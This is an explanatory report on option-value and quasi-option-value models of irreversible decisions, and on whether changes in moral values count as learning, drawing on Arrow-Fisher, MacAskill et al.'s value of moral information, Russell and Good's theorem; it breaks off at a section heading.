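# Whether moral and preference change counts as learning in option-value models

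## The option-value model and what it assumes about information

Option-value models are economic models of irreversible decisions. Their central result is that when people expect to know more in future, keeping the decision open has value beyond any benefits they get while waiting. Economists built the first such models in the 1970s to assess projects that destroy natural environments, and the same reasoning now appears in work on business investment and climate policy.

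The reasoning seems to apply to moral questions too. A generation that is unsure of its moral views has a reason not to build them into arrangements that its successors cannot change, because those successors may know better. But people's values also change without anyone learning anything, as when tastes shift or when people and institutions work to shift them. So before anyone can estimate the value of waiting, they have to decide whether the change in values they expect is information. That depends on conditions that were in the economists' model from the start and that cause few problems when the decision is about a forest.

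### The land-development problem

The standard problem comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits in certain important cases, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Claude Henry, who published *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* the same year, coined the term "irreversibility effect". *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes this effect as a fall in the expected net benefits of development once one recognises uncertainty and learning.

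A choice is irreversible here if undoing it later is impossible or would take too much money or time. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, include both cases, and illustrate the first with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. If a legislature keeps the geysers as a park, it can later repeal the law and use the heat to generate electricity. If it starts with power stations, it cannot get the geysers back, because mining the hot water lowers the pressure underground until they stop.

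The model has two periods and one tract of wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) present it in *Option Value*, using a notation devised by Michael Hanemann that is simplified here. In the first period, a planner either preserves the land (0) or develops it (1). If the planner preserves it, they face the same choice in the second period; if they develop it, it stays developed. The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁. The second-period benefits, B₂, depend on the state of the land and on an unknown, θ, such as the medicinal value of a plant that grows there. Because benefits change in proportion to the area developed, developing part of the land is never better than developing all or none of it.

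Everything now hangs on what happens to θ between the periods. Let N(0) and N(1) stand for the values of preserving and of developing when nobody will learn anything more about θ. Let L(0) and L(1) stand for the same two values when θ will become known before the second decision. Then:

- N(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- L(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- N(1) = L(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

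E is an average weighted by today's probabilities. Without learning, the planner chooses the second-period use with the highest average value. With learning, the planner sees θ first and chooses the best use for that value, and E averages the results of those choices. Early development has the same value in both cases, because it can't be reversed whatever the planner learns about θ.

Quasi-option value, as Hanemann defined it, is L(0) − N(0), the value of preserving with learning minus the value of preserving without it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If early development is so lucrative that the planner will go ahead whatever the prospects of learning, information about θ is worth nothing to that planner. Quasi-option value can still be positive, because it measures what learning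 would add if the planner were to preserve.

The prefix "quasi" distinguishes the concept from an older "option value" that Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Weisbrod's version derives from aversion to risk. Arrow and Fisher's version doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it appears even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

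### Why learning cannot hurt in this model

For any value of θ, the better of the two uses is at least as good as preserving and at least as good as developing. The same holds on average, so E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] is at least as large as both E[B₂(0, θ)] and E[B₂(1, θ)]. It is therefore at least as large as the larger of the two, which is the second term of N(0). L(0) and N(0) have the same first term, B₁(0), which cancels, so L(0) − N(0) is zero or more. Fisher and Hanemann reach the same result in one line from Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

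Quasi-option value is zero when the same use is best whatever θ turns out to be. Graham-Tomasi (1985) notes that the prospect of learning then has no effect, because nothing the planner could learn would show the original decision to be a mistake.

The correction can be large enough to matter in practice. Fisher and Hanemann studied a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of maize in Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would. Although expected future benefits were much higher for development ($3.111 billion) than for preservation ($0.763 billion), quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas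 a planner who overlooked the chance to learn would develop for any excess.

A positive quasi-option value does not necessarily make waiting the right decision. The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, L(0) − L(1), which can be negative. A planner who knows that better information is coming may still be right to build now if the early benefits outweigh the value of that information.

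Their proof also requires what they call independent learning, meaning that information about θ arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. They defend this as the normal case. Botanists learn about a plant's medicinal properties by studying it, not by clearing its habitat, though an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Krutilla had called the assumption "very important" and treated whether it holds in a given case as an empirical question.

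Two further limits apply to the advice drawn from the model, not to the sign of quasi-option value. First, when the planner can develop any fraction of the land, the prospect of learning does not always favour developing less of it at the start. Fisher and Krutilla credit Hanemann with showing this, though Graham-Tomasi recovers the usual result for one model with diminishing returns. Second, when there are more than two periods, or when each option leaves some later choices open, learning may add value to both options. The correction is then the difference between two values of information, and it can favour either option.

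Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value, from the theory of business investment, measures how much more it is worth to be able to postpone a project and learn than to have to choose immediately between doing it now and never doing it (Traeger 2013, *What's the Option?*). Quasi-option value measures only what learning adds if the project is postponed whether or not anyone learns.

### A running example

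The following example is invented for this report. An assembly has drafted a constitutional rule on a contested moral question. It can make the rule permanent now or leave it open to revision. The assembly assigns a probability of 0.6 that the rule is right, in which case having it is worth +10, and 0.4 that it is wrong, in which case having it is worth −10. Having no rule is worth 0 either way. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out anything that happens before the rule could be revised.

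| | Rule is right (0.6) | Rule is wrong (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent now | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Revisable, no learning | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Revisable, perfect learning | +10 | 0 | 6 |

A permanent rule has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the rule is revisable but nobody learns anything, the later assembly faces the same odds and keeps the rule, because 2 is more than the 0 from repeal, so the power to revise adds no value. If the later assembly knows for certain whether the rule is right, it keeps a right rule and repeals a wrong one, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

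Quasi-option value is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. This equals the probability that the rule is wrong times the loss that repeal averts, or 0.4 × 10. In Graham-Tomasi's two-state version of the land problem, the correction is likewise the expected loss, discounted for time, in the cases where the planner would undo the decision if possible.

Definitions of quasi-option value vary slightly, but the differences don't matter here. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments. The assembly can commit to a permanent rule, worth 2, or to permanently having no rule, worth 0. Under this definition, the quasi-option value is again 4.

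Freeman's confusion is easy to reproduce with these numbers. Suppose a permanent rule also spares the country a long quarrel over revision, and that this is worth 5. Permanence is now worth 7 and revisability with perfect learning is still worth 6, so the assembly should entrench the rule. Quasi-option value is still 4, so a side benefit of permanence has to exceed 4 to justify giving up the chance to learn, whereas without learning any side benefit would be enough.

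All of this assumes that the later assembly's verdict reflects knowledge of whether the rule is right. If that assembly merely has different preferences, the table no longer applies as it stands.

### Four assumptions inside the formula

The environmental economists took changing valuations into account. In a study of pollution control, *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) say that a planner may learn by waiting both how a lake responds to pollution and how much people will value the lake. If the planner protects the lake and future generations turn out to care little for it, pollution can resume, but if the planner lets the lake die, it can't be restored for generations who turn out to prize it. In this treatment, the values of later people are one more unknown, part of θ, and finding them out is learning in the same sense as finding out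 how pollution affects the lake.

That seems right for an authority whose task is to provide what people will want, because later demand is a fact that it doesn't yet know and that time will reveal. The assembly in the running example wants the rule to be right. In its view, a later majority against the rule matters only to the extent that the majority has understood something the assembly missed. Both planners can use the same formula for L(0), but they put different inputs into it, so it helps to see what each part of the formula requires.

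First, the model scores outcomes by one fixed standard. B₂ is the same function in L(0) and N(0). Graham-Tomasi's 1993 survey, which extends the problem to any number of periods, uses a single payoff function at every date, and only the state of the resource and the decision-maker's beliefs evolve. The decision-maker can have any degree of uncertainty about what the function will yield. But if the function differed between the cases with and without learning, L(0) − N(0) would mix the effect of learning with the effect of a change of scale, and the proof above would fail.

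The information is also exogenous, meaning that neither its arrival nor its content depends on what the decision-maker does. Exogeneity is a more general name for independent learning. (If either the arrival or the content depends on the decision-maker's choice, the information is endogenous.) Graham-Tomasi says explicitly that his decision-maker cannot choose among the "experiments" that produce the signals, and that no action on the resource alters their results. Fisher and Hanemann allow for two sources of information, the passage of time and a separate programme of research. In the running example, exogeneity means that the 0.6 and 0.4 are the same in every row of the table, and that the later assembly receives the same evidence whatever today's assembly decides, with entrenchment affecting only whether it can use that evidence.

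A third requirement is that the later decider updates correctly. With perfect learning this hardly looks like an assumption, since the decider sees θ. It is a substantive assumption when information is partial, as in the multi-period models. There the decider sees a signal that is more likely in some states of the world than in others, and revises the earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state is proportional to the old one multiplied by the probability of that signal in that state. A decider who misreads the signals will keep some wrong rules and repeal some right ones, so the first step of the proof, that for each θ the later choice is the better of the two, fails.

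Finally, the model assumes that the later decider acts on the result and does so by the same standard as the first. The "max" inside the expectation expresses this assumption. In Fisher and Hanemann's pollution model, the authority makes each later choice optimally given its earlier choices, whatever they were, and "optimally" refers to the same net benefits it maximises from the beginning. In effect, a single planner lives through all the periods. This is a fair simplification for a public agency with a settled mandate, but successors in general need not share their predecessors' aims. The assumption is also separate from correct updating, because a person can learn exactly what θ is and still choose by a different standard. If such a successor chooses d(θ) on learning θ, the value of preserving is B₁(0) + E[B₂(d(θ), θ)]. This can be smaller than N(0), so giving the successor more information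 may leave the first planner worse off by the first planner's own standard.

### Discovery, drift and induced change

These assumptions give a way to sort changes in values that does not depend on whether one approves of the change.

Discovery is a change in values that tracks something the earlier valuer was uncertain about. All four assumptions still hold. The assembly has a credence of 0.6 that its rule is right, so its own standard already allows for the rule being wrong. When later people reject the rule because it is wrong, they are applying that standard with better information, much as the owner of a wild plant applies the old price list to a newly found drug. They have acquired moral information, which is roughly anything that ought to change one's credence in a basic moral claim. The figures of 6 and 4 in the running example are for the purest form of discovery, in which the later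 assembly is certain and never mistaken.

Drift is a change in values that nobody directs and that doesn't track anything of that kind. It violates the assumption that the later decider acts by the earlier standard. A later assembly whose values have drifted repeals or keeps the rule for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty behind the 0.6. Information can still be exogenous, since tastes may change in the same way whatever today's assembly does. Later people can also still update well, since they may be excellent judges of fact.

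Induced change is a change in values caused either by the choice under assessment or by a party that shapes people's values. If the choice itself is the cause, the assumption of exogenous information fails, because a generation raised under a permanent rule may come to find it natural, while one raised under a revisable rule may not. If an outside party is the cause, the information can still be exogenous in the strict sense, since propaganda may reach the later assembly whatever the present one decides. Correct updating then fails if the party distorts the evidence, and the shared standard fails if it changes people's aims directly.

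A real change of values may contain some of each. People in a movement can notice a wrong that earlier people were unsure about and, in the same years, pick up habits of feeling that have no particular basis. The three terms therefore apply to components of a change, and anyone calculating option value has to estimate how much of the expected change belongs to each.

The model also has to specify whose values are used to score outcomes. The present standard uses today's credences over moral hypotheses, so a successor's decision is scored by how good it is on each moral view, weighted by how likely the assembly now thinks that view is. The later standard uses the values people hold when the outcomes occur. Under pure discovery, revisability is worth 6 on both standards in the running example, where later people value the rule at +10 when it is right and −10 when it is wrong, and today's assembly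 expects them to find it right with probability 0.6.

Under drift, the value of revisability depends on which standard we use. On the present standard, the later decider uses the wrong measure, so revisability may be worth little. On the later standard that problem disappears, since the people who decide are also the people whose values count. The pollution authority that aims to supply whatever later generations want has in effect adopted the later standard, so it can treat their tastes as θ and keep the rest of the model. The assembly can do the same only if it stops asking whether the rule is right and asks instead whether later people will like it. Even then, the model fails when the choice itself causes the change in values, because the people judging the outcome would have different values in each row of the table.

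## Moral change as discovery and the value of moral information

If a change in values is a discovery, the assumptions of the option-value model hold, and the gain from waiting for it should be calculable in much the same way as the gain from waiting for news about a wild plant. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) shows how, by applying a standard method from decision analysis to uncertainty about how to evaluate outcomes. Analysts normally take that evaluation as given and use the method to calculate what more facts, such as a weather forecast or a market survey, would be worth to someone with a decision to make.

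### The definition and the formula

Moral information, in their sense, is anything that, if a person has it, ought epistemically to change their confidence in at least one fundamental moral proposition. It could be an experience, an argument, an intuition or knowledge of a moral fact. They chose the wording to stay almost neutral about what moral facts are and how people come to know them. The word "epistemically" restricts the definition to changes that evidence or good reasoning supports. If someone offers you a reward for believing that eating meat is wrong, the offer gives you a reason to want the belief, but it isn't moral information.

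An earlier definition in MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) covered changes of belief about any moral proposition, fundamental or not. Restricting the definition to fundamental propositions matters because a person who learns how much caged hens suffer may well change her mind about cages, even though she has only learned a fact about hens.

To put a value on moral information, MacAskill and colleagues need a way to assess decisions when the decider is unsure which moral theory is true. They use choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given theory. Expected choice-worthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the decider's credence in each. The expected value of moral information is then

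Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × max { Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) × CWᵢ(A) } − max { Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A) }

where C is the decider's credence, the Tᵢ are the moral theories she takes seriously, CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A on theory Tᵢ, the Iⱼ are the ways the information could turn out, and "max" picks the best available option. In the first term she learns how the information turns out, revises her credences and then chooses. In the second she chooses on her present credences. This is the comparison between preserving land with and without learning, with moral theories in place of the unknown θ.

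The book notes that the formula assumes a "perfectly rational and enkratic agent". An enkratic agent does what she judges she ought to do. Without that assumption, the information may be worthless. For example, a trader who knows he is too lazy to book a market stall, whatever the weather, gains nothing from a forecast.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins objects to the related idealisation that an agent's preferences follow whichever moral theory she is considering. Most people compromise between morality and self-interest, so he would value an option by how much the agent desires it on the supposition that a given theory is true. Moral information is then worth less to people who are less moved by morality. An assembly thinking about its successors would partly have to predict how much morality will move them, since people who learn that a profitable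 rule is wrong may keep it anyway.

### Malaria nets or cage-free hens

In the book's main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can fund the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, where she expects every $100 to produce one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), roughly a year of life in good health, for a total of 100,000 QALYs. Or she can fund campaigns for cage-free eggs, where she expects every $100 to let 3,800 hens live outside cages, for a total of 380 million hens. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no moral value. She gives 1 per cent credence to the view that sparing one hen the cage is worth a hundredth of a QALY, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million QALYs. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 QALYs, less than that of the nets, so she should fund the nets.

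Suppose she could find out for certain which view is right. There is a 99 per cent chance that the answer would not change her decision, and a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to the hens and gain 3.7 million QALYs. The information is therefore worth 37,000 QALYs in expectation, and at $100 per QALY she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the $10 million. If $10 million is all she has, she should be willing to spend up to about $2.7 million of it on the answer.

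No real source is that reliable. Suppose instead that she consults the philosophical literature on animals and expects the majority opinion there to be right 90 per cent of the time. The majority will favour the hens with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.8 per cent, and most of those cases will be false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a verdict for the hens should raise her credence that they matter from 1 per cent to 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or 8.3 per cent. That is still low, but the stakes are high enough for her to switch. The table shows how the value of the information changes with the reliability of the source.

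| Reliability | Chance of a verdict for the hens | Her credence after that verdict | Value of consulting the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | about $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $298,860 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 |

The value reaches zero in the last row because no verdict would change her decision. The hens are the better choice only if her credence that they matter exceeds 100,000 ÷ 3.8 million, or about 2.6 per cent. A verdict from a source that is 70 per cent reliable would raise her credence to at most 2.3 per cent, so she would buy nets whatever the philosophers had concluded. She would still have acquired moral information, since a favourable verdict should more than double her credence, but it would be of no use to her in this decision. On these figures, a verdict has value only if its source is more than about 73 per cent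 reliable.

MacAskill and colleagues assume for simplicity that the source errs equally often in both directions, and they leave open which error is more common in philosophical argument. In this example, raising the 90 per cent source's false-alarm rate by ten percentage points would reduce expected QALYs by 9,900, whereas raising its rate of missing a real wrong by the same amount would reduce them by only 3,700. False alarms have far more chances to occur because the decision-maker thinks the hens very probably don't matter.

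The authors present the figures as an idealisation, with realistic costs and invented credences. An earlier version in MacAskill's thesis, which used different numbers, had a foundation spending about 38 per cent of its budget on perfect information. The authors also stipulate that a QALY has the same value on both moral views. Elsewhere in the book they point out that a view can raise the relative standing of animals either by valuing animals more than ordinary morality does or by valuing humans less. If the view that favours hens put a QALY at a hundredth of its value on the other view, perfect information would be worth roughly $37,000 instead of $3.7 million. Makins regards comparing values across moral theories as a basic difficulty for the whole approach, because nothing within the theories fixes a common scale.

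A person can also spend time to get moral information, which is closer to what an assembly does when it waits. In the book's example, Sophie is choosing between becoming a lawyer, which would let her help her family, and working for a charity that saves lives abroad. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times more than benefits to strangers, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the view that they matter equally. On these credences she should become a lawyer. But if she has forty working years available, she should be willing to spend up to a little over sixteen of them studying ethics to get perfect information about the question. If a few years of study would teach her most of what she needs, further study might not be worth the time, and according to the book she could also lose career options by studying for too long.

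### When the choice has to stay open

Hanemann's distinction between quasi-option value and the value of information in a decision as a whole also applies to moral information. Here, quasi-option value is the expected value of moral information given that the choice is still open.

In the running example, perfect learning raises the value of a revisable rule from 2 to 6, a quasi-option value of 4. If the verdict is only 90 per cent reliable, the later assembly keeps a right rule nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten. The expected value is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, and the quasi-option value is 3. Even a source that is 70 per cent reliable, which was useless to the foundation, would be worth 1 here, because the assembly starts much closer to even odds.

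If permanence also brings the side benefit of 5 from the earlier example, the assembly will entrench the rule whatever it expects its successors to find out. The moral information is then worth nothing in the decision as a whole, though its quasi-option value is still 4.

MacAskill argued in his thesis that the value of moral information gives people a reason to keep their options open, and he applied this to the risk of human extinction. The argument needs one more step when the person who learns is not the person who decides now. The head of the foundation will use her own new credences, but the assembly has to rely on other people's. It gets the full 4 only if those people learn what it would have learned in their place and then act on it.

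### Changes of view that do not count

The definition of moral information covers only warranted changes of view. A pamphlet that persuades readers by misquoting the other side may change their credences, but it ought not to, so it gives them no moral information. The formula has the same restriction, because C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) is the credence a rational agent would have in Tᵢ after learning Iⱼ, whatever the actual reader believes.

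So the formula can't be used to determine whether an expected change in values is a discovery. One has to decide that first, then use the formula to value the changes that are. An option-value model needs the same sorting before it can treat later values as information.

The problem becomes practical when MacAskill and colleagues discuss how to estimate the value of studying ethics. They suggest asking how likely you are to have changed your moral view in an epistemically warranted way after a period of investigation, and how much better your new decision would be. To estimate that likelihood, you could look at how many months you have already spent on such research and how often you changed your view. But that record includes all the changes, warranted or not. In another chapter they mention someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she is reading, and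 a simple count would treat each of those swings as learning.

Scoring unwarranted changes at zero would also be too generous. If the head of the foundation switches to the hens for reasons unconnected with whether hens matter, her credence should still be 1 per cent, and the switch loses 62,000 QALYs in expectation.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney raised a version of this objection, which the authors report in a footnote. He suggested that frequent changes of moral view may be evidence of overconfidence rather than of rational updating. Someone who was too sure of the old view and is now too sure of the new one may have learned very little, even though their view has changed a great deal.

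They accept part of this, saying that people are often overconfident about morality and probably often overreact to new moral considerations, which may reduce the apparent impact of studying moral philosophy. But overconfidence can also stop people from changing a view they ought to change, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They add that studying moral philosophy exposes people to a wider range of arguments, and that some views, such as that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, seem more common among philosophers than among the public.

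The point about resistance is a good answer to anyone who wants to discount every change of view, because if people often resist good arguments, they may change their views less often than the evidence supports. It is less reassuring about how much real deciders would benefit. They may overreact to some arguments and ignore others, and these errors don't cancel out, whereas the formula assumes a perfectly rational agent who makes neither. The difference between philosophers and the public is also hard to interpret. It could arise because study improves people's judgement, or because people who already held those views were more likely to become philosophers. The reply makes it plausible that some changes are discoveries, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how many.

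### Whether true moral information always helps

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows that consulting a perfectly reliable source can do harm even if everyone responds to it correctly, depending on how the decider combines the theories she is unsure about. His example concerns a dispute about rational choice, but his formal results also cover disputes about what is good.

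Rita can keep a sticker, which is worth 32 to her, or stake it on a fair coin. Heads wins her a mug worth 96, and tails leaves her with nothing. Under standard expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. Under a rival theory that permits risk aversion, one squares the probability of doing better before multiplying, so the gamble is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24 and she should keep the sticker. Rita thinks each theory is equally likely to be correct. An oracle offers to tell her which one is correct.

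If she consults the oracle, she will gamble if expected utility theory is correct and keep the sticker if the other theory is. That gives her a quarter chance of 96, a quarter chance of nothing and a half chance of 32.

| | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Expected choice-worthiness | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
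| Consult the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

On both theories, gambling at once is better than consulting the oracle. Consulting the oracle therefore also has lower expected choice-worthiness (31 against 36), which averages the two theories' values. Any other rule that follows the theories whenever they agree will give the same ranking. Good's theorem states that free evidence never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation, but it doesn't rule out this result, because Rita may stop maximising expected utility once she hears the answer.

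Russell thinks the problem arises because the averages include what a theory implies about cases where it is false. The 40 in the expected-utility column partly reflects such implications, and he sees no reason for Rita to care about them. He therefore considers a conditional version, which uses each theory to evaluate a plan only in cases where that theory is correct. Consulting the oracle then scores 48 in half the cases and 32 in the other half, for an average of 40, which makes it the best of the three options.

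The formula in *Moral Uncertainty* gives the same 40, because it applies each theory after the decider has learned that it is true. Russell says that the book takes expected choice-worthiness for granted and that its argument for the value of moral information doesn't generalise. The choice between the two methods matters even in the book's own example. On the view that hens don't count, finding out before acting is worth 99,000 QALYs, since there is a 1 per cent chance that the money will go to hens. On the other view it is worth 137,000. The unconditional average is 99,380, less than the 100,000 from buying nets without asking, so only conditional scoring yields the gain of 37,000.

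We have to take the same care with the running example. Leaving the decision to a perfectly informed successor is worth 6 on the view that the rule is right and −6 on the view that it is wrong, since there is a 0.6 chance that the successor will keep the rule. Averaging these values by today's credences gives 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, which is worse than making the rule permanent. The figure of 6 in the table is conditional, so when the assembly uses the present standard, it has to score what its successor does in each case by the view that is true in that case.

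Russell proves that someone is always willing to learn the whole normative truth exactly when they rank options by combining the verdicts each theory gives on the supposition that it is correct, in such a way that a better verdict from one theory never makes an option worse overall. If learning parts of the truth must also always be worthwhile, the combination has to be a sum. Russell doesn't claim that everyone must accept these principles, but someone who rejects them can't assume that moral learning never has negative value.

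Accepting them also has a drawback. Rico is unsure between the same two theories, this time in their conditional forms. He can take a sure 23 or accept a gamble on two coin tosses. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, it pays 96 for two heads, nothing for heads then tails, and 32 if the first toss is tails. On the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 22 before any toss, so Rico should take the sure 23. But if he sees the first toss, the gamble is worth 24 on that theory after heads and 32 after tails, and it is still worth 23 on expected utility theory, so he should gamble whichever way the coin lands. Watching the first toss therefore amounts to accepting a gamble he should reject, so he should refuse to watch.

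So long as risk aversion might be rational, nobody can always value both normative and empirical information. Russell sees three ways to respond: stop always valuing normative information, give it precedence over empirical information, or take the conflict as support for theories on which avoiding information is sometimes rational. He says he doesn't know which is right.

The conflict does only limited damage to option-value reasoning because, as Russell notes, it need not arise when the rival theories disagree only about how valuable outcomes are and all handle risk in the standard way. The assembly's uncertainty is of this kind. A planner who expects to learn both how a lake responds to pollution and how much the lake matters can count both as gains, provided she is certain about how to treat risk. If she gives some credence to a moral view that calls for special aversion to risk, she can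 no longer assume that both kinds of learning add value.

### What there could be to discover

A later change of values can be a discovery only if there is something for it to track. What that could be depends on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, the assembly's 0.6 is its credence that the rule fits the moral facts, and a later change of mind is a discovery if people made it in response to evidence or arguments bearing on those facts. People may respond badly to that evidence or those arguments, and the assembly can't test their verdict as a botanist would test a claim about a plant. But both assemblies are trying to answer the same question, even if their members were brought up very differently.

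Other views tie value to the attitudes people would have under better conditions, for instance if they were fully informed and reasoned well. People can be wrong about what those attitudes would be, and reflection or experience can show them their mistake. A later assembly's discovery about its own attitudes is also information for today's assembly if well-informed members of both would want the same things. Otherwise, the later assembly could learn exactly what it would want on reflection and still tell today's assembly little or nothing about the uncertainty behind the 0.6. It would then be an unreliable source for the calculation, even if it made no mistakes about its own values.

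The hardest case is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires, or states like desires, rather than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that its defenders struggle to make sense of moral uncertainty. Moral judgements vary both in how certain a person is and in how much importance she attaches to the thing in question. She may be unsure that autonomy has great value but quite sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. A belief can capture both, since one can have any degree of confidence in a claim about any degree of value. A simple desire varies only in strength, so if its strength represents importance, it has no other feature to represent certainty.

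The authors argue that certainty about a desire is different from its robustness, meaning how firmly it would resist new information. The newspaper reader feels sure of each opinion while she holds it, even if new information would easily change it.

Michael Ridge defines moral certainty partly as confidence that a suitable ideal adviser would approve of an act, and partly as the strength of one's desire to do what that adviser would approve of, relative to one's other desires. The authors object that falling in love would then make a person less certain of her moral views, merely because some of her other desires had grown. Andrew Sepielli separates certainty, which is how strongly one favours blaming an act, from severity, which is how much blame one favours. Being certain that murder is a grave wrong, for example, is being strongly in favour of blaming it severely. This solves the original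 problem, but the authors doubt that degrees of being in favour of something can share a scale with degrees of belief.

That doubt matters for the value of moral information because, to use Bayes' rule, the head of the foundation has to combine her certainty that hens matter with the probability that philosophers will say so. It isn't clear that she can if her certainty is the strength of an attitude and the probability is a degree of belief. Sepielli could follow Mark Schroeder's suggestion that believing a claim is itself a way of being in favour of something, roughly of proceeding as if the claim were true, but Schroeder concedes that this view has many drawbacks.

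For option value, the best non-cognitivist reply is probably a simpler one by James Lenman. He holds that wondering whether an act is wrong means wondering whether an improved version of oneself would disapprove of it, where "improved" is purely descriptive and means something such as better informed and cleverer. Certainty is then an ordinary degree of belief about what the improved self would think, and importance is the strength of that self's disapproval. The formula can therefore be applied, because what the improved self would want is unknown and people can learn about it by gathering facts and thinking harder.

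MacAskill and colleagues object that Lenman's account captures only uncertainty about a matter of fact, namely what a person's improved self would approve. A person can also doubt whether that self's approval is a sign of rightness, and the account has no way to represent this doubt. They don't claim to have shown that no non-cognitivist account could succeed. A non-cognitivist who uses Lenman's account can still treat much moral change as discovery, when it brings people closer to what their improved selves would approve. But the account doesn't extend to changes in what people count as an improvement. If later generations came to trust the judgement of the devout over that of the well informed, today's assembly would have to treat the change as drift, because its model would contain no unknown that the change could provide information about.

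## Tests that separate learning from other changes of mind

Philosophers who study rational belief have tried to distinguish learning from other changes of mind by the form of the change, without first settling what there is to discover. Their tests compare a person's current opinions with those she expects to hold later. These tests grew out of a theorem about why information is worth having.

### Good's theorem

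In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a person who will respond to it by conditioning. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Conditioning means that when a person learns E, and nothing more, her new credence in any claim A equals her previous credence in A given E.

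Suppose she can either choose an act now or first see the result of a free experiment, which will be one of e₁, e₂ and so on. Let b be the act with the highest expected utility on her present credences. Its expected utility is an average over the possible results:

EU(b) = Σₖ P(eₖ) × EU(b | eₖ)

If she waits, she can choose the best act given the result she sees, and b is still available. So, as in the land problem, the average value of her later choices, Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | eₖ), is at least EU(b). It is higher if some possible result would make another act better than b. The results here can be weak evidence, whereas the planner in the land problem learned θ itself.

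The assumptions Skyrms finds in the proof resemble those of the option-value model. The experiment must not alter what it measures. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The person must also be certain that she will update correctly and act on the result. If a captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever she observes, she is better off not looking.

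These cases are fanciful, but even in ordinary life it is demanding to assume that people are certain how they will update. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people have good reasons to be unsure of this, and that their uncertainty can rationally require them to refuse free and relevant information. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" before examining what the proof presupposes. An assembly has more to be unsure about than Good's decision-maker, because other people will do the updating.

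Moral questions raise a further difficulty, because moral reflection rarely delivers a result one could write down as E. Part of this problem also arises for ordinary perception. A glimpse of a chair in a dim room may make someone more confident that it is green without making any proposition certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's theorem to uncertain evidence of this kind. Skyrms goes further and considers someone who makes no observation and simply thinks about a subject, hoping for insight. He finds that the theorem still holds if her present credences are related to her later ones in a certain way.

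That condition is the conditional form of Reflection, a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

P(A | later credence in A will be x) = x

If it holds for every x, then so does the expectation form:

P(A) = the average of the possible later credences in A, weighted by how likely each is today

Probability theorists call a quantity with this averaging property a martingale. The conditional form implies the expectation form, but not vice versa.

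Skyrms's general proof needs both the expectation form and the conditional form. Each possible credence has a best act, whose expected utility is calculated using that credence. By Jensen's inequality and the expectation form, the average of these expected utilities over the possible later credences is at least as high as the expected utility of the best act on today's credence. But this average measures how good the later person will think her choices are. Skyrms uses the conditional form to convert it into how good today's person should expect those choices to be.

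### Huttegger's reversal

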